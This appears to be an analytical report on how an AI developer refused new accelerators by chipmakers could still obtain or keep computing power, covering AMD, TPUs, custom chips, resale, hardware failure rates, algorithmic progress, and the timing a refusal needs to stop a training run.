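| 2025 | Broadcom and Anthropic | $21 billion of TPU racks | 2026 | The Decoder |
| 2026 | AMD and Meta | Up to 6 GW | 2026 | The Business Times |
| 2026 | AMD and Anthropic | Up to 2 GW | First half of 2027 | AMD |
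| 2026 | Broadcom and Anthropic | $161.2 billion of TPU leases | 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | Google and Anthropic | At least $114.5 billion | 2026 | Tom's Hardware |

The Anthropic deals may overlap, because Google and Broadcom develop TPUs together. Not all of them give Anthropic ownership of the equipment. The 2025 Google deal gives it access through Google's cloud, and the $161.2 billion is rent on equipment leased for five years. A lessor can usually take equipment back if the customer defaults.

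A newcomer couldn't expect the terms AMD has given large AI companies, because AMD has no reason to give away stock for a small order. OpenAI and Meta each received warrants, which are rights to buy AMD stock, for up to 160 million shares, according to Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026). They can use the warrants only if they meet purchase targets and AMD's stock price rises enough. AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If a Helios rack draws about as much power as a Rubin rack, 50,000 AMD accelerators would need 125 to 174 megawatts, or 2 to 3 percent of what OpenAI or Meta agreed to.

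### Buying from AMD

AMD is the most likely alternative because it sells complete racks and doesn't develop frontier models that compete with its customers'. But it can't meet existing demand, as its chief executive, Lisa Su, acknowledged on the November earnings call. She expects revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027, with data-center chips making up four-fifths of sales, according to The Indian Express' *AMD forecast eases AI spending fears as data-center sales surge*. That growth leaves some room for new customers, although AMD needs the same scarce high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia.

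AMD's earlier deals give a rough idea of the wait. The company announced its OpenAI deal in October 2025. A month later, Su said AMD was "planning multiple quarters out" to make sure power and parts were available, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. OpenAI was running work on its first Helios racks about 13 months after the announcement, and Anthropic's first deliveries should start 5 to 11 months after its deal was announced. On those schedules, a newcomer that signed in December 2026 would get its first machines between May 2027 and January 2028. It might wait longer, since AMD helped these customers plan their sites.

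AMD's hardware may not cost much more than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's agreement with AMD should exceed $20 billion if Anthropic takes all the initial capacity. If that means the first gigawatt, an AMD cluster of 125 to 174 megawatts would cost at least $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, compared with $2.6 billion to $2.8 billion for 695 GB300 racks. If it means the full 2 gigawatts, the AMD estimate would halve.

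The larger expense is software, because most AI code runs on Nvidia's CUDA platform and moving it takes engineers' time. Yaz Palanichamy, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Observer that AMD's recent updates had made the work easier. A developer could start converting its code while waiting for the racks, as long as it had some AMD machines to test on.

AMD could also refuse the order, and it could blame scarcity as easily as Nvidia can. It has ties to the newcomer's competitors, since OpenAI and Meta may become its shareholders and it has a financial interest in Anthropic.

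### Will Google sell TPUs to a competitor?

Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026 but didn't name the customers, according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, described three ways to get TPUs: renting them from Google, buying them for one's own building, and going through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Of the three, only buying them protects the developer from a cloud cutoff.

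Google says it has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms and retailers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*. Most of them probably rent the chips rather than buy them.

Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027, for $84 billion. Those TPUs would use about 20 times the power of a cluster of 50,000 Rubins. TD Cowen forecasts $62.5 billion in TPU revenue for 2027 and Wells Fargo $99 billion, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Google* (2026). Much of this revenue would come from existing deals, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to record most of their revenue in 2027.

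Google also puts its own needs first. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July that "our first priority" was the computing power Google needs to compete at the frontier. Google would therefore supply its own models and existing customers before a newcomer. If Google's cloud business had cut the developer off, Google would be very unlikely to sell it the hardware instead.

A refused buyer that turned to TPUs would wait at least nine months if Anthropic's experience is typical. In April 2026, Anthropic signed for several gigawatts of TPU capacity that it expected to start using in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). The buyer may not pay more for hardware. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that TPUs cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia's GB300 racks cost $26 billion to $28 billion per gigawatt if the power figure includes cooling and other site overhead.

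Moving software to Google's TPUs has become easier. In October 2026, Google released TorchTPU, which runs code written for PyTorch, the most common framework for building AI models, on TPUs mostly without rewriting. Meta already uses it to run models for its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Meta used an older bridge between PyTorch and TPUs from 2020 to 2023, then canceled its contracts, so its return suggests the software has improved. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and Meta had help from Google's engineers.

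### Designing a custom chip

A developer can avoid depending on another company's product line by designing its own accelerator, but it would still need a partner such as Broadcom to prepare the design for production. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, thinks making a working chip in a laboratory is relatively easy and producing hundreds of thousands at an acceptable cost is the hard part, according to Techzine's *Broadcom*.

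Developing custom chips has been slow even for OpenAI. It was already working with Broadcom when the two announced their partnership in October 2025. As of March 2026, Broadcom was aiming to ship the first chips in 2027. It expects OpenAI to deploy most of the chips, more than 5 gigawatts, in 2028.

A developer refused at the end of 2026 would be unlikely to have 50,000 chips of its own design by 2029. Designing a chip usually takes more than a year. The designer then normally makes a test batch, checks it and starts volume production. Each production run typically takes 19 to 22 weeks, so the two runs take 38 to 44 weeks, and any serious flaw adds another run.

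Broadcom's supply is also largely committed. Tan told investors in September that Broadcom had secured the parts to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027, but that "our demand actually exceeds this outlook", according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. He expects Anthropic to add 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 and 10 in 2028. With the gigawatt due in 2026, Anthropic's total would be about half of the roughly 32 gigawatts Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028, a figure from The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*.

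Anthropic now also depends on Broadcom for financing. Broadcom supplies its chips, leases them to it and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could limit its access to computing power, and that some defaults could make much of its rent due immediately. A developer would have to pay cash to avoid such terms.

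### Most of these chips come from TSMC

A buyer who switches to another chip designer often still depends on TSMC, which makes the processor dies for Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's chips. DIGITIMES estimates that TSMC will package 85.8 percent of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, leaving about 3.7 million for other companies.

TSMC could easily refuse to make a developer's custom chip, because the design would need its factory. Stopping the developer from buying AMD racks would be harder, because TSMC's customer is AMD and the chips don't have the final buyer's name on them when they leave the factory. TSMC would have to make AMD promise not to supply the developer, and AMD could ask Intel to package some of its chips instead.

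Intel is the main exception to TSMC's control of packaging. Its EMIB process connects dies through small silicon bridges built into the substrate. Amazon plans to use it for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google for a new TPU in the first half of 2028, according to UDN. Analysts cited by UDN expect Intel's capacity to equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2028 figure would be 15 to 17 percent of the 260,000 wafers a month they expect from TSMC at the end of that year.

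Intel would need five or six days to package 50,000 Blackwell-sized accelerators at its 2027 rate, but Google has already reserved capacity there. The dies would probably still come from TSMC, so Intel's packaging reduces a buyer's dependence on TSMC without ending it.

### Chinese chips

Chinese chipmakers can't meet domestic demand for AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei should make 1.6 million in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about a million together, and Cambricon 300,000. China's total supply is up to 3.5 million, including about a million chips made overseas, while demand is well over 5 million. The shortfall of at least 1.5 million chips would fill thirty clusters of 50,000, and demand could more than double in 2027.

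Huawei's Ascend 910C outperforms the workstation cards that Nvidia can still sell in China in most respects. Chinese companies still want the Nvidia cards, partly because their code runs on CUDA. If they will buy weaker cards to avoid Huawei's software, a developer elsewhere would find switching expensive too. The developer would also take a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export rules.

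For a Chinese developer, domestic chips may still be the best way to own a large cluster. They just wouldn't be frontier accelerators.

### Buying machines that others already own

Resale is the fastest route but supplies the fewest chips. The November export rules left only a few thousand B300s without a destination, and most owners have little reason to sell while rents are high. At $7.19 an hour, a B300 rented out all year earns about $63,000. A server with eight of them sells for about $600,000, or $75,000 per chip, so the rent covers the price in about 14 months, before power and other costs. An owner would want much more than the original price to sell.

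The largest reported stock of unused accelerators is about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for China's government to allow large imports. That figure looks too high, because Observer reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the October quarter, enough to buy 64,000 H200s at $37,500 each, roughly last year's price there. Even 64,000 would be enough for a newcomer. But H200 servers now sell in China for about three times as much as a year ago, so the owners would probably rather wait for permission than sell elsewhere.

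Buying a whole company can deliver tens of thousands of accelerators at once, already installed and powered. Nvidia normally couldn't stop the sale, because it wouldn't be supplying anything. But it is hard to find a company whose machines aren't already committed to customers. Nscale and Lambda have promised Anthropic capacity until 2033 and 2034 respectively, and a buyer of either company would take on its commitments. Another AI developer that uses its own cluster would be a better target than a neocloud.

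The buyer also has to satisfy the company's lenders, which can often demand repayment when a borrower changes hands. Large American mergers usually require a 30-day review, which regulators can extend for months. The buyer would have to pay for the whole business as well as the accelerators. Fifty thousand B300s would cost about $3.75 billion as new servers and could earn up to $3.1 billion a year in rent, so the current owner could reasonably ask for several times the hardware's price. If the company is a neocloud backed by Nvidia, Nvidia could withdraw its support after the sale.

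### Workstation cards and smuggled servers

Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation card needs no export license, but it is also scarce. Stockton reports in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* that Chinese buyers will get only about 1 percent of their orders over the next few months.

The cards are a poor substitute for accelerators. A B300 has 3.4 times the memory and can read from it 5.7 times as fast. Matching the total memory speed of 50,000 B300s would take 285,000 cards, which would cost about $3.2 billion and draw 171 megawatts. The cards also lack NVLink, so they exchange data much more slowly, which matters a great deal when thousands of chips train one model. A developer that Nvidia has refused would still be buying Nvidia's product, though perhaps through resellers who don't know about the refusal or don't care.

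Illegal diversion means moving controlled chips to a country or customer that export rules forbid. In October, a B300 "rack" reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, about 4.7 times the $600,000 it costs elsewhere. The $600,000 price suggests that the "rack" was a single server with eight accelerators, since a full GB300 rack costs several million dollars. The high price in China suggests that few of these servers reach the country. At that price, 50,000 B300s would cost $17.5 billion instead of $3.75 billion. A cluster that size would also be very hard to hide, because it needs about 100 megawatts and regular repairs.

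An American developer would have no reason to pay that premium if Nvidia had declined its order, because it could buy the same servers from a willing owner in the United States. That resale would be a crime only if a government had forbidden it or the developer had lied to get the machines.

### Going back to renting

A developer that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them, but the cloud provider could also cut it off. The choice of hardware to rent is widening. Oracle will offer Google's TPUs in its cloud from 2027, according to TechRadar's *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*. Google's venture with Blackstone aims to have 500 megawatts of TPUs by 2027, enough power for three or four clusters of 50,000 Rubin chips, according to DonanımHaber's *Google, yapay zeka çiplerini ilk kez dış müşterilere açıyor*.

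A developer that suppliers consider risky may have to pay more. The Chinese AI company Moonshot held talks about renting at least 8,000 Blackwell accelerators in Europe. Under one proposal, it would pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to Tom's Hardware.

A long contract protects a tenant only if the provider can't end it early. Anthropic rents Nvidia accelerators from SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, for up to $120.5 billion. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The shortest quoted wait for a GB300 in November was 14 weeks, eight days longer than the notice period, so a tenant that ordered its own racks on the day it received notice would lose the rented machines before the first new ones arrived.

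## What does a supply refusal do to a developer that already owns its cluster?

If every chipmaker refused to supply a developer that owns 50,000 accelerators, the developer could still start a training run the next day, provided it could get software and repairs. As rivals kept buying, its cluster's size relative to the largest clusters would fall to about 40 percent of the present level after a year and 16 percent after two. But better training methods could make the same machines do several times as much useful work, so the developer's models would probably keep improving.

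### Stock and flow

A supply refusal stops new machines from arriving, but the developer keeps the ones it has and loses them only as they break. A cloud cutoff takes away the machines the developer is already using.

Suppose two developers each use 50,000 B300s. One owns its chips, and the other rents them under a contract that the provider can cancel on 90 days' notice. If the provider gives notice on the same day that chipmakers refuse to sell the owner any more, the renter will have no chips after 90 days. The owner will still have about 48,850, even if its chips fail at 9 percent a year, a high published rate.

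### When a seller can refuse

| Time of refusal | What the developer loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before it orders | Its chance to join the queue | Try another chipmaker, with its money intact |
| After it pays, before anything ships | The machines, and months of waiting | Demand a refund or sue, then start again elsewhere |
| Partway through delivery | The racks that haven't shipped | Train on the racks it has |
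| After installation | Nothing at first | Train on the whole cluster |
| When it wants to expand or replace machines | Growth, and later its spare parts | Train on a cluster that slowly shrinks |

A refusal probably does the most damage between payment and shipment, because by then the developer has waited, prepared a building and tied up $2.6 billion to $2.8 billion. Even with a full refund, it could wait another 5 to 13 months for AMD's machines. There seems to be no public case of a chipmaker doing this to a named developer. The closest case is Nvidia's November halt in Southeast Asia, which interrupted deliveries to existing customers, but the reports don't say how many had paid.

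Refusing to expand a cluster also differs from refusing to replace its chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the number of chips in the leading clusters and the performance per chip each grew 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2025. If a chipmaker replaced an owner's old chips with new ones but refused to sell it any more, the owner would fall behind only in the number of chips. At that rate, its cluster's size relative to the leading clusters would fall to 63 percent of its present level after a year and 39 percent after two.

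### How fast would the owner fall behind?

Researchers compare clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing performance. By the measure in the American export rules, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so 50,000 B300s are about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million. The new owner's cluster would start at roughly 15 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

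Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that continues, a cluster that stays the same size falls to 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40 percent of its starting share of the largest cluster after one year and 1 ÷ 2.5² = 16 percent after two. This owner would go from 15 percent of the largest cluster to 6 percent and then 2.4 percent.

The growth rate is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data, which end in March 2025, cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. In those data, company-owned clusters grew faster than the rest, at 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI has since found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3 times a year. Its list of planned sites implies slower growth of about 2.2 times a year, with the largest site going from 1.1 million H100-equivalents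 in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. Construction plans often slip, so even that could be too fast.

### How many machines would break?

Most public failure rates for modern accelerators come from one training run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions while training Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, according to Data Center Dynamics. That is about one for every 50,000 hours of accelerator use, the rate that Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses. At that rate, a cluster of 50,000 accelerators would have one interruption an hour, or 8,760 a year. If each one destroyed an accelerator, the owner would lose 17.5 percent of its cluster a year.

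But an interruption doesn't always mean an accelerator has died. Network switches and cables caused 35 of Meta's interruptions, and engineers can often clear a fault by restarting the machine. SpaceDaily gives a lower annual failure rate of 9 percent, which it also attributes to Meta's work on Llama. That figure seems to come from the same run, in which faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and their memory caused 72. Those 220 interruptions in 54 days amount to about 1,490 a year, or 9 percent of the 16,384 GPUs. So the 9 percent also counts interruptions, and the permanent loss was probably smaller.

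Older machines have lasted longer. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95 percent of its best-cooled GPUs survived three years, a loss of less than 2 percent a year. Survival depended heavily on cooling. Even in the coolest section, just over 60 percent of the GPUs in the highest positions survived six years, a loss of about 8 percent a year. Modern accelerators draw more power than Titan's did, so 2 percent is an optimistic rate for a B300.

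The claim that accelerators last three years at most under heavy use deserves little weight. Some critics of AI spending make it, but Goedecke traced it to an anonymous Google architect, apparently speaking in a paid interview.

If a fraction f of the accelerators fails for good each year, the number left after t years is:

accelerators left = 50,000 × (1 − f)^t

At a 2 percent annual loss rate, the owner has 49,000 chips after one year and about 48,000 after two. At 9 percent, it has 45,500 and about 41,400. The next table combines these losses with the growth of leading clusters. Each range runs from the result at 9 percent to the result at 2 percent, and 100 percent is the owner's position relative to leading clusters on the day of the refusal.

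| Growth of the largest clusters | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times a year (planned sites) | 41 to 45% | 17 to 20% |
| 2.5 times a year (Pilz and colleagues) | 36 to 39% | 13 to 15% |
| 2.7 times a year (company-owned clusters) | 34 to 36% | 11 to 13% |
| 3.3 times a year (largest single sites) | 28 to 30% | 8 to 9% |

Breakage matters much less than growth elsewhere. Most of the owner's decline would happen even if no accelerator ever failed.

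Spares can delay the losses. Epoch AI calculates that a training cluster needs only about 0.3 percent of its capacity as idle spares, assuming replacements take about a day. A refused owner might never get replacements. For a cluster of 50,000 accelerators, 0.3 percent is 150 spares, which would last 12 days at the 9 percent loss rate and eight weeks at 2 percent.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examines two and a half years of errors on Delta, an academic cluster. It projects that larger systems would need much more spare capacity, between 5 and 20 percent.

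| Spares bought before the refusal | How long they last at 9% loss | How long they last at 2% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 12 days | 8 weeks |
| 2,500 (5%) | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 (20%) | 2.2 years | 10 years |

Keeping five percent spares would mean buying 35 extra racks, for $130 million to $140 million at the rumored GB300 price. A developer that feared a refusal could easily justify that expense. Once the spares run out, the cluster gradually shrinks as hardware fails.

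The chips would probably become outdated before they wore out. Epoch AI looked at five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, and found that developers kept using them for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. GB300 racks reached mass production in late 2025, so if they follow that pattern, developers would stop using them for frontier training between early 2028 and spring 2030.

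### What better algorithms add

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of almost three times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. At three times a year, the owner's chips would do the work of three times as many after one year and nine times as many after two.

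The table multiplies these gains by the share of hardware left at the 9 percent loss rate. A value of 1 equals what the full cluster could do on the day of the refusal.

| Algorithmic gain per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 times | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 5.3 times | 4.8 | 23 |

Algorithmic gains of only 10 percent a year would make up for the breakage. But rivals can use better algorithms too, so the owner would still fall behind them at the same rate unless it found methods they don't have. A refusal could therefore push a developer out of the lead without stopping its models from getting better.

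### Would the gains continue on a frozen cluster?

Past gains came while clusters were growing quickly, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may be a consequence of that growth. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was the discovery that developers should train smaller models on more data for the same computing budget. The owner already has both improvements, so if this estimate is right, it can't count on a threefold gain every year, though the estimate relies on extrapolation. If scale accounted for one of two equal factors in the threefold gain, a developer with a frozen cluster would gain a factor of about 1.7 a year, close to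 the slowest estimate in the table.

Some improvements don't need a large cluster. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer, and the owner has about 21,000 times that much hardware. But Barnett counted innovations without weighing how much each one helped, so the large gains could still come mainly from experiments that need much more compute. Among the innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled each year. At that rate, a research program that takes up 5 percent of the owner's cluster now would take up 20 percent in two years.

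Some gains also need new chips. Between 2019 and 2025, developers moved much of their training from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which chips can process faster if they have circuits for those formats. The owner could use any format the B300 supports but would miss the benefits of later ones.

Customers also compete with researchers for the same machines. Users of DeepSeek's website and app began running into limits on its chat service on November 15, 2026, when Chinese developers were short of computing power and releasing new models more slowly, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). If an owner uses half of its cluster to serve customers, and usage quadruples in a year while each request comes to need a third as much computing power, serving them will take two-thirds of the cluster and leave a third for training. The smaller share for training would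 hurt a company that depends on its customers for revenue, but an owner determined to train a particular model could turn its customers away and use the whole cluster for training.

### A dangerous model may not need a leading cluster

Falling behind the largest clusters matters less if a dangerous model can be trained on a smaller one. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company clusters have consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs, not counting earlier experiments. If that ratio still holds, the new owner's cluster, with 15 percent of the leading cluster's performance, would be enough for the largest runs. With leading clusters growing 2.5 times a year, it would fall below a tenth of the leading cluster's performance after about five months.

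Meta's Llama run used about 885,000 H100-days of computing, an H100-day being one H100 running for a day. The computing used by the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If that trend continues from mid-2024, a leading run at the end of 2026 would need roughly 32 million H100-days, which the owner's cluster could finish in about six months. A leading run a year later would take it more than two years. These estimates assume that Llama was close to the largest model of its time and that a B300 trains 3.4 times as fast as an H100, which real training may not achieve.

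The owner might not need to match next year's leaders, though. If an ability that worries governments appears in today's best models, the owner could train a model with that ability in about six months. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a year from now the same job would take about ten weeks, even on a cluster that had lost 9 percent of its machines. A refusal keeps the owner from training the most capable future models, but it does little to prevent a danger that today's computing power can produce.

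### Chinese developers under chip limits

Chinese companies working under American chip limits are the closest real comparison. They are an imperfect test because they have been able to rent machines abroad, buy domestic chips and learn from American models.

Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, rents its computing power and prefers providers outside China. It expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 months or longer if it loses all overseas access, according to an unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report. The same person thinks its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot had also reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. These delays would come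 from losing access to existing machines, which a developer that owned them wouldn't face. The estimate also assumes the worst case, whereas BIS now plans to review requests to continue existing services case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is closer to an owner with limited hardware. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), in November. The new rules could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It claims GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If the claim is true, better design made up for a lot of missing hardware.

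Computing limits aren't the only cause of these delays. American companies have become better at blocking distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and one person told Reuters that this was part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects the distillation barriers to slow updates to existing models soon, while limits on computing power mainly affect the large initial training runs behind new flagships. So a developer that owns its cluster but is refused new chips would probably keep releasing regular updates while its next big model ran late.

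Domestic chips have filled only part of the gap. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training of its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026. But Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't specify which stage of training used its chips. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for domestic ones is unreliable and poorly documented. It estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's total computing output would then be about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

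A cluster can grow and still fall behind. Epoch AI projects that the Horinger site will expand from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 in early 2028. By then the largest planned site should have 3.7 million, so Horinger's capacity would fall from 7 percent of the largest site's to about 4 percent. After a year of refused supply and 9 percent losses, the new owner's 50,000 B300s would still have more capacity than the expanded Horinger site. Huawei also plans to double Horinger's power to reach that size, while the refused owner's electricity use wouldn't change.

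### How early would a refusal have to come?

To stop a training run, sellers have to refuse before they ship the machines it needs. Epoch AI's records show that Colossus 1, xAI's cluster in Memphis, grew from 25,000 to 100,000 H100s in three weeks in 2024. Much of that hardware was probably on site already, since xAI and Nvidia both said that building the whole cluster and bringing it online took 122 days (about 17 weeks). Nvidia's sellers took about a week to act on the November export rule. Adding that week to the 3-week and 17-week figures, a regulator would have to order the refusal at least 4 to 18 weeks before the planned start of training. If it first needed 60 days to review the buyer, it would have to begin 13 to 27 weeks before the start.

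Because racks arrive in batches, a refusal has to come earlier to stop a training run that needs only part of the cluster. Suppose a developer orders 695 GB300 racks on December 1, 2026, and receives 25 a week starting March 9, 2027. By March 23 it has 75 racks, or about 18,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. With those racks it could repeat that run in about seven weeks. A refusal in April would come too late to prevent this, but it would still block a run that needed the whole cluster, because the last racks aren't due until September 14.

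Refusing to supply more chips cannot stop a training run that fits on machines the developer already has. Developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it during or after training, when the hardware is already installed. To prevent the run, a chipmaker or regulator would have to act months earlier, based on the developer's previous models or its plans.
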